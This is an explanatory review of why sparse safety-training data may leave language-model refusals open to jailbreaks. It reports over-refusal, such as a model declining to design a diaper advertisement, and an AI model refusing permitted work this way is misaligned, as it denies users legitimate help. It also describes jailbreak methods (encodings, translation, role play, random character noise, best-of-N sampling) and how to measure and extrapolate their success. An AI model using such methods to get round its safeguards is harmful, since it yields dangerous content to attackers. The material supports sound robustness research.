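# Why sparse harmful examples in safety training leave language models' refusals open to small changes in the prompt

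## How models learn to refuse, and the claim that their examples are too few

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers who release them as assistants also train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud, but these refusals are unreliable. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. Some jailbreaks make only a small change to the refused request, such as altering a few characters, rephrasing it, or translating it into another language. According to one explanation, developers teach refusal with a small and narrow set of examples, while the model has learned to process a far wider range of text. The model therefore refuses harmful requests that closely resemble those examples but fails to refuse others.

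### From pretraining to refusal

Training happens in stages. During *pretraining*, the model processes a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next token. It can then continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. In *instruction tuning*, developers show the model requests paired with good answers, and it learns to respond as an assistant. *Safety training* teaches it to refuse harmful requests. In practice the last two stages overlap, because developers often mix refusal examples with instruction-tuning examples such as math problems and chat.

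Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released all of its training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then two shorter stages on selected material and long documents. Three stages of post-training follow. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written answers. In preference tuning, it sees two answers to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, which a checking program or another model scores. The first two of these stages include safety examples, but the reinforcement learning covers mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, not safety. Not all safety training follows this recipe. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes reinforcement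 learning from human feedback as a typical method.

Safety training can also begin during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports on models pretrained with safety reflections. It measures the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Before any fine-tuning, the ASR on one benchmark was 9.89% for an ordinary model, 2.92% for a model pretrained with the reflections and 1.01% for a variant of the method.

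A single refusal example is short. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) prints one in full from a safety set for models that reason before they answer. The user asks where witnesses live or work in order to harass or threaten them. The reasoning that follows covers the relevant policy, the user's openly stated intent, and the decision to decline without giving any information. The answer has three sentences: an apology with a refusal, a statement that harassment is harmful, and a reminder to respect other people's privacy and safety. In training, the model receives the request as input and learns to reproduce only the reasoning and the answer. Developers leave out the reasoning for models that do not reason at length.

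Other models usually write these examples. For STAR-1, DeepSeek-R1 received each request with a written policy and produced the reasoning and the refusal, which GPT-4o then graded. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a similar process at NVIDIA. The developers wrap unsafe prompts in instructions that steer the model towards a safe reply. These instructions vary by topic, so that replies to requests about self-harm, for example, suggest a helpline. A classifier then filters the replies.

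Refusals resemble one another much more than ordinary answers do. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) likens refusal training to teaching a model one nearly constant output for a wide range of inputs. In one of its experiments, models fine-tuned on fixed refusals learned to reproduce them almost perfectly within roughly 100 training steps, on both the training prompts and held-out harmful prompts. They learned a fixed reply unrelated to safety just as fast. This complicates the coverage explanation. Refusal spreads easily to new harmful prompts like those in training, so any shortage of examples must appear on other kinds of prompts.

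### How small the safety sets are

Two recent open models illustrate the proportions. Olmo 3 draws its safety prompts from three public datasets, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists about 4,000 safety examples for a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, compared with millions each for chat, mathematics, code and science. The table's total for that model is the sum of the paper's counts.

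| Model and stage | All examples | Safety examples | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 2,268,468 | 89,642 | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 Think, preference tuning | 200,000 | 11,881 | 5.9% |
| Olmo 3 Think, reinforcement learning | about 100,000 | no safety domain | – |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, supervised fine-tuning | about 26.6 million | about 4,000 | 0.015% |

Safety examples make up an even smaller share of the training data once pretraining is included. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens, against 5.93 trillion in the main pretraining stage. If safety examples took up 4% of the post-training tokens, as they do of the fine-tuning prompts, there would be about one safety token for every 3,300 in pretraining. This rough estimate probably overstates the safety share,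 since a refusal tends to be shorter than a worked proof.

The number of examples is a poor guide to their *coverage*, however, meaning how much of the range of harmful requests they represent in topic, wording, language and format. Wang and colleagues began with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 public sources. After they removed duplicates, near-duplicates and anything too close to their test questions, 40,961 remained. From these they chose 1,000 that had top grades for quality and were balanced across eight categories of harm. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the 1,000 gave safe responses to 93.3% of prompts, averaged over four benchmarks. The same model trained on SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 examples, reached 70.6%. Better coverage may have contributed, but Wang and colleagues mostly credit the policy-based reasoning and the strict grading, and a lower-graded selection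 of 1,000 reached only 83.9%. Since a large set can be mostly repetition and a small one can work well, the raw counts above are weak evidence for the explanation on their own.

Some gaps come from how developers build the training sets. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a "data-coverage problem" in a pipeline where the model under training writes its own refusals and a classifier checks them. If no refusal passes the check, the pipeline drops the prompt from the set. It therefore probably loses some of the prompts on which the model most needs training, since the model failed to refuse them acceptably even when instructed to refuse. The paper's remedy is to retry these prompts and, if that fails, to attach a neutral refusal from elsewhere.

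The same work finds that the harmless examples in the data can be sparser than the harmful ones, which can lead to *over-refusal*, the refusing of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. In *Beyond Safe Data*, a model called SafeLM declined to design a diaper advertisement because it would not help with anything about children's products. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes such cases to cues that harmful training examples share with innocent requests. In its experiments, over-refusal remained strong after a general set of harmless instructions was added, but harmless examples built around the same cues reduced it. A developer who trains a model to refuse more kinds of harmful request therefore also has to find harmless requests that resemble them. Adding these can reduce safety. When Wang and colleagues added harmless lookalikes to their 1,000 examples, the score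 for answering borderline but harmless questions rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the average safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

### What counts as a small change

Research on language models took the idea of a perturbation from image recognition, where an attacker alters a picture's pixels so slightly that it looks the same to a person, yet the classifier gives the wrong label. A common limit on the change is 8/255, which means that no pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move by more than 8. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of robustness research on language models, explain that this limit is a proxy for whether the picture still looks the same. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a cat with a dog, but that would change the right label, so a new label from the classifier wouldn't be a mistake.

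*The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) points out that language is discrete, so a reader can see every change of wording or spelling, whereas small changes to pixels can go unnoticed. An attacker also has less reason to stay close to the original prompt, because a harmful answer is a failure whatever prompt produced it. For that reason, Rando and colleagues see no meaningful bound on jailbreaks comparable to the one for pixels.

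For text, a *perturbation* is a change to a prompt that keeps its harmful meaning, such as noise in the characters, a rewording, a translation or an added string. "Small" can mean that few characters change, that the meaning stays the same, or that the attacker needs few attempts. A change can be small in one sense and large in another. A translation may replace every character while keeping the meaning, and deleting the word "not" reverses a sentence by removing three letters. An attacker who tries ten thousand random misspellings makes a tiny edit each time, but the search as a whole is large. A count of characters is objective but a poor measure of harm. Sameness of meaning is closer to what matters, though someone has to judge it. The number of attempts measures the attacker's effort, which the operator of a public service would want to know, but it doesn't measure how far the successful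 prompt is from the refused one.

### Where the explanation came from

The explanation in its usual form comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two ways safety training fails. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict so that the model complies instead of refusing. The second is *mismatched generalization*, where a prompt falls outside the safety training data but the model can still interpret it using what it learned in pretraining, so it answers as it would any other request.

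Their clearest example of a mismatch was a harmful request written in a standard computer encoding, which looks like gibberish to a person. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model they tested, mostly could not read such requests. Its responses were unclear 91% of the time and harmful 3% of the time. GPT-4 could read them, and it gave harmful answers to 34%. Harmful answers were more common in the model that could read the encoding, as one would expect if it had learned to understand requests in forms it had not learned to refuse.

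Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, most of them built on the two ideas, against these models and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and labelled the results by hand. They used one set of 32 harmful prompts from the companies' safety testing and a second set of 317, which they did not look at until they had collected the responses. Without an attack, GPT-4 answered 3% of the first set and Claude v1.3 answered none. For every prompt in that set, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. On the larger set, they tried only the three best attacks, and at least one worked for 96% of prompts on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude v1.3. These figures are for models from spring 2023 and should not be used to judge current ones.

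Wei and colleagues' results for Claude v1.3 bear directly on whether more examples would help. Anthropic seems to have trained the model to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed, including one that worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the first set. But for each of the 32 prompts, at least one other kind of attack succeeded, so the training apparently protected only against role play. Claude v1.3 also refused a harmless request in the same role-play framing, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the framing more than the harm.

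The researchers acknowledged that they could not see the training data of any of these models, so they inferred that a type of prompt was missing from it because the prompt looked unnatural. Their strongest attacks also combined both failure modes, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Later authors have restated the idea more broadly. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes safety training as prone to overfitting, or fitting the patterns in its limited data too closely. Saglam and Kalogerias call the vulnerability fundamental, because models learn alignment from finitely many examples while the possible inputs are effectively unlimited. But finite examples alone can't explain the vulnerability, since everything a model can do comes from finitely many examples, and models routinely handle questions in wordings that were not in their training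 data. The explanation must also assume that refusal generalizes less far than the abilities it should restrain.

### Three claims and three rivals

The explanation contains three claims that researchers can test separately. The first is that safety data leave out some kinds of harmful requests, which may be defined by topic, language, format or way of asking. Anyone with access to the data can check this once they have decided what makes two requests similar.

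The explanation also requires refusals to fail more often on prompts unlike the safety training examples than on prompts similar to them. A fair test would compare equally harmful requests from both groups, and the tester must know what the model was trained on. If refusals failed equally often in both groups, the explanation would be wrong, even if the safety training sets were small.

The last claim is that adding examples in an uncovered region should improve refusal both there and on related requests that the new examples do not include. The role-play result counts against this, although it comes from one old model and depends on a guess about how that model was trained. If new examples helped only in their own region, the gaps would still be real, but developers would have to find and fill each one separately.

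Three rival explanations could account for some or all of the same failures. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt can lead a model to help rather than refuse even when the safety examples cover the request well. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, so a model that starts without refusing tends to keep answering. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, find that which jailbreaks work on a model depends more on chance differences between pretraining runs than on the pretraining data.

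## How robustness is measured, and how far the numbers can be trusted

To test any of these explanations, researchers must measure how often refusals fail. They choose harmful requests and ways to change them, collect the model's answers, decide which are harmful, and combine those decisions into a score, usually the attack success rate (ASR). Each choice can move the score by tens of percentage points, even when the model stays the same.

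### Choosing requests and perturbations

HarmBench, released in early 2024, has 400 harmful test requests, sorted by topic and type, and a classifier that labels answers as harmful or harmless. Researchers often use part of the set, such as 159 direct requests that need no extra context. StrongREJECT, from the same year, is mainly useful for its grading scheme, which scores how much an answer would help someone who wanted to do harm. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score if researchers tested only for harmful answers, so they also need to test for over-refusal. XSTest does this with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), and includes 200 harmful prompts for contrast.

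In the autumn of 2026, researchers were still taking requests from HarmBench, AdvBench (2023) and JailbreakBench (2024). Because these sets are old and public, developers may have trained on them. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review and benchmark of jailbreak research, ran two extra experiments to check this for HarmBench and concluded that exposure to the set could not account for newer models' better scores.

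Testing the coverage explanation requires measuring how closely each request resembles a model's safety training examples. The public sets also don't include this measurement, and outsiders can't make it if the model's training data are secret.

Many tests are also small. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used 50 AdvBench requests, which earlier researchers had selected to remove near-duplicates. With 50 requests, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

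The tester then decides how to change the requests. One option is to apply a fixed list of methods, such as translation or ready-made framings, to every model. Another is to try random changes, such as noise in the characters, until one succeeds or the budget runs out. A third is an *adaptive attack*, in which the attacker designs the method with knowledge of the defence and often revises each prompt based on the model's last answer. Random noise tests how fragile refusal is close to a given prompt, while an adaptive attack gives a better idea of what a determined person could obtain.

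### One answer or many

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the pick is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the answer hardly varies. Most people use models at higher settings.

A model that refuses a request once may not refuse it every time. When Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B each of their 50 requests once, without any jailbreak, none of their three judging methods counted a harmful answer. They then repeated each request 100 times in the same words, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a common program for running open models. One judging method counted at least one harmful answer for every request, and another did so for half of them. Some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject,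 so the first method's 100% is probably too high.

Random perturbations are harder to interpret because every new perturbation is also a new sample from the model. To separate the two effects, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried up to 10,000 versions of each HarmBench request with randomly changed characters, and also repeated the unchanged request 500 times. After 500 attempts on three commercial models, the perturbed requests had succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as the unchanged ones, so the perturbations themselves had an effect. But when the researchers resubmitted a successful prompt, it got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. If sparse coverage left regions where a model never refuses, a prompt that landed in one should keep working. Most of these prompts seem only to have made a harmful answer more likely.

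Xu and colleagues measured how much the results of 13 attacks varied between attempts. They used each attack to generate ten prompts for each of 12 harmful questions, then computed the standard deviation of the outcomes, which is 0 when all ten attempts end the same way and about 0.5 when half succeed. The attacks' averages ranged from 0.03 to 0.44, and the attack with the highest average success rate (66.6%) was also the least consistent. A single run of a strong attack can therefore be misleading about any one request. A low standard deviation doesn't show that an attack is strong, because an attack that always fails also scores 0.

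### Deciding which answers are harmful

The cheapest judge is a list of phrases typical of refusals. If an answer contains none of them, the attack counts as a success. Other testers use a trained classifier, or a general language model with written grading instructions. In the StrongREJECT scheme, the judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates from 1 to 5 how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is. The score is

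z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8,

which runs from 0 to 1. An answer that is not a refusal and gets 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. With a cut-off of 0.5, it counts as harmful. An answer with two ratings of 3 scores exactly 0.5 and does not.

Nguyen and colleagues applied one judge of each type to eight attacks on three small open models. The table gives the ASR for some of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

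| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Language model with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training text | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated rewording | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first among the eight attacks under two of the judges and last under the third. When the researchers read one model's 50 final answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. Translated requests are a standard example of prompts that the safety data doesn't cover, so this error matters for the coverage explanation. A high ASR for them may mean that the model misunderstood the task. The judges also differ in more than strictness, because the classifier found far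 more harm than the StrongREJECT judge in the answers to translated requests but none in the answers to nested fiction.

Someone has to read the answers to find out which judge is wrong. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) ran two automated judges on the same 4 million answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Granite Guardian flagged about 4.4% of them as harmful and the HarmBench classifier about 0.3%. Biroli then labelled 500 answers by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the answers that Granite flagged were harmful, against 79% for HarmBench. HarmBench was more precise, but it caught only 30% of the harmful answers that at least one judge had flagged, while Granite caught 85%.

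Both judges may have missed many more harmful answers. About 3.8 million answers had no flag from either judge, and three of the 96 sampled from this group were harmful. The sample is tiny, but at that rate the group would include roughly 119,000 harmful answers, compared with about 29,000 among all the flagged ones. Biroli counted an answer as harmful even if it gave the content only partly or in a degraded form, so many of the missed answers may be of little use.

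*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is a broader audit, with 6,642 human labels for answers from four open models under five attacks. The researchers tested four automated judges on a selection in which half the answers were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges did only slightly better. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged about 45% of the answers that a Llama model gave to unperturbed requests, and about 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because on several requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

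These figures describe hard cases, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged. That left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. Xu and colleagues compared total scores and got a milder result, with ASRs from their automated judges differing from the human ones by 0.34 to 11.66 percentage points. Both results can be true, because easy refusals raise a judge's overall accuracy and false alarms can cancel out missed harmful answers in a total. But a small error in the total is little help when the difference between two attacks or two defences lies in the hard cases.

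The disagreement is partly about what counts as harm. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted any attempt to comply as harmful, even when the instructions would not have worked. Under the StrongREJECT scheme, a vague or unconvincing answer gets a low score. The first definition suits a study of whether models keep refusing, which is what the coverage explanation is about, while the second is closer to measuring how dangerous an answer is.

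### Adding up the attempts

Suppose that a single attempt on one request has a probability p of getting a harmful answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all N of them fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *ASR@N* is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts obtains a harmful answer. Its expected value is the average of this chance over all the requests:

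ASR@N = 1 − average over requests of (1 − p)^N.

If p is 0.1% for every request, a single attempt almost always fails, but ASR@1,000 is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Someone who can automate the attempts is therefore likely to succeed even when the failure rate is too low to notice in an ordinary test.

The average hides differences between requests. Suppose that p is 1% for half of them and zero for the rest. After 100 attempts, the first half has a success rate of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so ASR@100 for the whole set is about 32%. If every request instead had a p of 0.5%, a single attempt would succeed just as often on average, but ASR@100 would be about 39%. After 1,000 attempts, the rate is about 50% in the first case and over 99% in the second. A tester who knows only the score for one attempt can't tell which case applies.

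For the same reason, rankings can change with the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared random character changes with strings generated by a trained model, using GPT-4.1 mini as the target. The random changes did worse on the first attempt but were ahead by the fifteenth. Nguyen and colleagues also found a reversal on one model, where repeated rewording beat nested fiction by 32 percentage points but trailed it by 50 when they limited each method to five answers per request. They had also cut the number of separate searches for the rewording attack, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole change.

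The formula applies to random perturbations, where attempts are independent, but not to adaptive attacks, where later attempts build on the model's earlier answers.

It does apply to a judge's mistakes, which accumulate in the same way. On the 20 requests that were hardest to break in Biroli's experiment, Granite flagged about 1.4% of the answers, nearly all of them wrongly. At that rate, a request that the model never answers harmfully has about a 76% chance of counting as broken after 100 attempts. Attacks that rely on many random attempts gain the most from such errors. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the random-perturbation attack had the highest ASR before correction for false alarms and the lowest after. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

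Hughes and colleagues avoided most of this inflation by reading every answer their automated judge flagged. But their method could undercount successful attacks. A false alarm sometimes ended the search on a request early, and when they later overruled it, they counted the request as a failed attack, even though further attempts might have succeeded.

### The dispute over extrapolation

Measuring ASR@10,000 on 159 requests can take 1.59 million answers, and a person or program has to judge each one. Researchers prefer to make a few hundred attempts per request and predict ASR@10,000 from the results.

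Hughes and colleagues found that the negative log of the attack success rate (ASR) after N attempts roughly followed a power law, −log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b), with a and b fitted for each model. They used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the ASR at 10,000 for text and at 7,200 for images and audio, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The predictions were too low for models with a high final ASR.

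Feng and colleagues offered a reason why a power law should appear. They assumed that p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. After many attempts, the only requests still unbroken are those with p close to zero, so the shape of the curve near zero determines how fast they disappear. For a Beta distribution, the unbroken share shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). A tester who has measured the ASR at n attempts can then predict it at N:

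ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α.

For example, if α is 0.3 and ASR@100 is 60%, the unbroken share halves with every tenfold increase in attempts, so the predicted ASR is about 80% at 1,000 attempts and 90% at 10,000.

In tests on HarmBench with three attacks, two models and two judges, the method's predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on the first 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which assumes that each request's success rate in the first 100 attempts is its true chance of success per attempt, was off by 12.04 points. It predicts that a request with no successes in those attempts will never succeed, but a request with a true 1% chance per attempt has a 37% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts.

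The Beta distribution does not fit every attack. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) combined several methods of attack and found that some requests broke on nearly every attempt, while many never broke in 100. No single Beta curve could describe both groups, so the researchers added a separate class of requests with a p of exactly zero. Nobody can tell from 100 attempts whether p is exactly zero for these requests or merely very small. This matters for predicting the ASR over more attempts, because it would level off if p is zero but keep climbing if p is merely small.

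Biroli disputes the power law itself, and replaces it with a model from physics in which a harmful answer requires crossing a barrier. Each request has a fixed barrier A, and each perturbation of it adds a random barrier h. At temperature T, the probability that one answer is harmful is

p = e^(−A − h/T),

with a maximum of 1. A follows a normal distribution across requests. The size of h also tends to differ from request to request. Five numbers describe a language model under one kind of perturbation: the average and spread of A, the average and spread of the parameter that governs h, and the correlation between A and that parameter. The same five numbers also predict what happens when the attacker draws several answers to each perturbed prompt.

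Under this model, fewer requests have a p extremely close to zero than under a Beta distribution. The unbroken share therefore falls at an increasing rate on a logarithmic scale, whereas a power law would give a constant slope. Biroli's measurements on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fit this pattern. Between 30 and 3,000 attempts, the exponent rose from 0.33 to 0.89 with Granite as the judge, and from 0.13 to 0.65 with the HarmBench classifier. This is good evidence against a fixed exponent, at least for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because the exponents come directly from the counts, without assuming the barrier model.

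Biroli then fitted the five numbers to runs with up to 100 perturbations per request and predicted the results up to 10,000. With Granite's labels, the predicted unbroken share was off by a factor of about 1.2 for both models tested, compared with 1.6 and 1.9 for the Beta method. The barrier model also did better than the Beta method with the HarmBench classifier's labels, so the result does not depend on Granite's many false alarms.

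The evidence for the barrier model covers a narrow range of cases. Biroli fitted it to five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using character noise like that of Hughes and colleagues and noise in the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a language model. Only someone with a copy of the language model can alter its embeddings. The runs to 10,000 perturbations used only embedding noise, on two Qwen models. Biroli tried character noise on one model, with at most 100 perturbations per request. So nobody has shown that the barrier model beats the power law for character noise on large commercial models, the case for which Hughes and colleagues proposed the power law.

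There are hints that the exponent might rise. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the more vulnerable models, and nine of Feng and colleagues' twelve predictions for 1,000 attempts were below the measured value. A rising exponent would cause such underestimates, though neither team set out to test for one. The choice of forecasting method makes little difference for short extrapolations. On the smaller Qwen model, the Beta and barrier methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Further out, a developer who relies on a power law risks underestimating how many requests will get past the model's refusals.

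Long extrapolations are also weak because the end of the curve depends on very few requests. Once an attack has broken all but the hardest request in a set, that request alone determines the rest of the curve. Earlier researchers had reported that the unbroken share eventually starts to fall exponentially, which Biroli attributes to the limited number of test requests. For the smaller Qwen model, Granite's false alarms on the hardest requests also affected the end of the curve.

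These methods all show how failure rates vary between requests, but not why. Uneven coverage in the safety training examples would produce wide variation, and so would other causes, such as a model's uncertainty about whether a request is harmful. None of the teams compared a request's failure rate with its similarity to those examples.

### Why fixed attack sets overstate robustness

The success rate on a fixed list of attacks is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker can also try attacks that aren't on the list. In Xu and colleagues' tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the rate varied widely between attacks. An attack that varies ready-made jailbreak templates succeeded on 1% of requests, while one that rewrites a request and hides it inside another task succeeded on 79.5%. A tester who used only the first attack would have concluded that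 the model was almost unbreakable. The average over all 13 attacks was 23.2%, which understates the risk because an attacker can choose the most effective one.

Published attacks also become less reliable tests over time, because developers can train a model to refuse a known type of attack, as Anthropic apparently did with role play for Claude v1.3. The model's score then improves even if it is no safer against other attacks. Chance differences between training runs also affect which jailbreaks work, so a list that exposes one model's weaknesses may miss another's.

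Adaptive attacks are a harder test. Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that such attacks beat 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Even if an adaptive attack fails, a better one may succeed. Only a *certificate*, a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the outcome, can rule out untried attacks.

### Measures beyond the success rate

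An ASR depends on which answers the tester happens to sample. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, propose measuring *harmful reachability*, the total probability that a model gives to answers a judge would call harmful. There are far too many possible answers to list, so the researchers follow only the most likely ones. At each step, they extend each opening with at most the two most probable next tokens. They stop after eight steps, which leaves at most 256 short openings for a judge model to label.

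They applied this measure to four open models and the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. At temperature zero, all four models refused every request, for an ASR of 0%, but their harmful reachability ranged from 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.211 for Mistral 7B. With 18 jailbreak templates, at least one template worked on every request for three of the models, giving each an ASR of 100%. Their reachability still differed, with a highest value of 0.782 for Mistral and about 0.91 for the two Qwen models.

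To check whether reachability predicts real failures, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full answers for each of 540 combinations of request and template and had a separate judge label them. Combinations with higher reachability produced harmful answers more often, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 depending on the model. Choosing the template with the highest reachability for each request gave a success rate 2.6 to 7.4 times that of choosing one at random.

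Eight tokens are only a few words, too few to contain much harmful information, so in practice the judge has to assess whether the answer is starting to comply. That fits the rival explanation that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, but the measure can misjudge an answer that starts to comply and then refuses, or starts to refuse and then complies. The measure also requires the model's token probabilities, which outsiders often can't get for commercial models.

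Xu and colleagues reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and found that 20 rated attacks by ASR alone. Their own framework, Security Cube, also measures an attack's consistency, its cost, how well it transfers to other models and how strongly it changes the target's *activations*, the internal numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. It rates defences by how much they reduce the ASR, what they cost and whether they impair ordinary tasks. For judges, it records cost and agreement with people and with one another.

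The framework scores a defence by the relative drop in ASR, so a cut from 100% to 10% scores 90%, the same as a cut from 10% to 1%, although the first defence leaves the model answering ten times as many harmful requests. Another measure shows whether an attack's success is concentrated on a few models. With ten models, it ranges from 0.1 (equal success on all) to 1 (success on only one). All 13 attacks scored between 0.11 and 0.16, so the measure barely distinguished them.

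Token use varied far more. On Llama 3 8B, the attack that used the fewest tokens needed about 890 per request, and the one that used the most needed about 444,000. The latter was also the most consistent of the 13, so an attacker with time and computing power might well prefer it. Someone with fewer resources could try the lightest attack on hundreds of requests using the same number of tokens. Token counts from an open model are a poor guide to how hard it is to break a deployed one, where the operator may add filters or suspend the attacker's account.

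## What theory says about rare examples and small perturbations

None of the measurements so far links refusal failures to gaps in the safety training examples. Mathematical results can help narrow the question. Some show how poorly a model can perform on rare inputs despite a good average, and others show how many examples a learner needs before small input changes stop mattering. Most of these results describe simplified learners, and several concern images or pretraining rather than refusal.

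### Why a good average allows failures on rare prompts

Suppose that a share α of all prompts is harmful, and that a model's error rate is E overall, E_h on harmful prompts and E_o on the others. The overall rate is a weighted average:

E = αE_h + (1 − α)E_o.

Since the last term can't be negative, E_h is at most E/α. If the overall error is 0.1% and harmful prompts make up 1% of the data, the error on harmful prompts can be as high as 10%, which happens when every mistake falls on a harmful prompt. Once the share of harmful prompts is no larger than the overall error, the limit reaches 100% and rules nothing out. Safety examples made up about 0.015% of Nemotron-Cascade 2's fine-tuning set, so a model could fail on all of them and still have an overall error of about 0.015%.

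Developers can avoid this worst-case bound by testing harmful prompts separately, but the same arithmetic then applies within the harmful prompts. If 1% of them are written in Zulu, a model that wrongly answers only 1% of harmful prompts may still answer every one written in Zulu.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, derive a bound with the same 1/α factor for pretraining. They compare the model's answers with those the world would supply, using total variation distance, which is 0 when two probability distributions agree completely and 1 when they have nothing in common. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected distance on harmful prompts is at most

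(1/α)(L + ϱ), where ϱ = √((KL + log(1/δ)) / 2n).

Here L is the average distance on the training data, n is the number of training prompts, and KL measures how far training moved the model from its starting point.

This theorem concerns imitation of the pretraining data, not refusal. A small distance on harmful prompts means the model has learned to answer them harmfully, as its sources would. Rarity therefore has the opposite effect here, because having fewer harmful prompts in the corpus weakens the guarantee that the model has learned to give harmful answers.

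With realistic numbers, the guarantee is very weak. Su and colleagues cite the Llama 2 report, which classed about 0.2% of documents as harmful, and they consider this a loose lower limit for α. At 0.2%, 1/α is 500. By their method, a model with a million parameters and 10 billion training prompts has a ϱ of about 0.007. Multiplying this by 500 gives a bound of 3.5 on a distance that can never exceed 1. For a billion parameters, ϱ is about 0.22, so α would have to be above 22% for the bound to rule anything out, even with a perfect fit to the training data. There is little doubt that pretrained models can produce harmful text, but the evidence comes more from observation than from this theorem.

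### Estimating what a safety set has missed

Testing a subgroup separately requires knowing that it exists. For kinds of prompt that nobody has listed, statisticians can estimate the *missing mass*, the probability that the next item drawn will be of a kind absent from the sample. Alan Turing's team found the standard estimate while deciphering the Enigma code, and Turing's co-worker I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing rule is

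missing mass ≈ f₁/n,

where n is the size of the sample and f₁ is the number of items that are the only one of their kind. To see why, take one item out of the sample and check whether the rest includes another of its kind. If not, the item would have been new to the rest, so the share of such items estimates how often a fresh item will be new.

In an invented safety set of 10,000 harmful requests, each labelled by topic, framing, language and format, 1,200 have a combination of labels that no other request shares. The rule gives an estimate that 12% of further requests from the same source would have a combination that the set lacks. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the rule's mean squared error is never much more than 0.62/n, which for 10,000 requests means a typical error of 0.8 percentage points or less. An error of that size matters more when the missing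 mass is itself tiny, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator gets the ratio of estimated to true missing mass right for every distribution.

The answer also depends on how finely someone labels the data. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to kinds with fewer than some chosen number of examples. They tried it on 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Labels for activity alone gave 14 kinds. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With still finer labels, about 95% of the probability fell on kinds with fewer than five examples. They found the same 95% in hospital data split by diagnosis code, but there were only 275 admissions, so few codes could have reached five.

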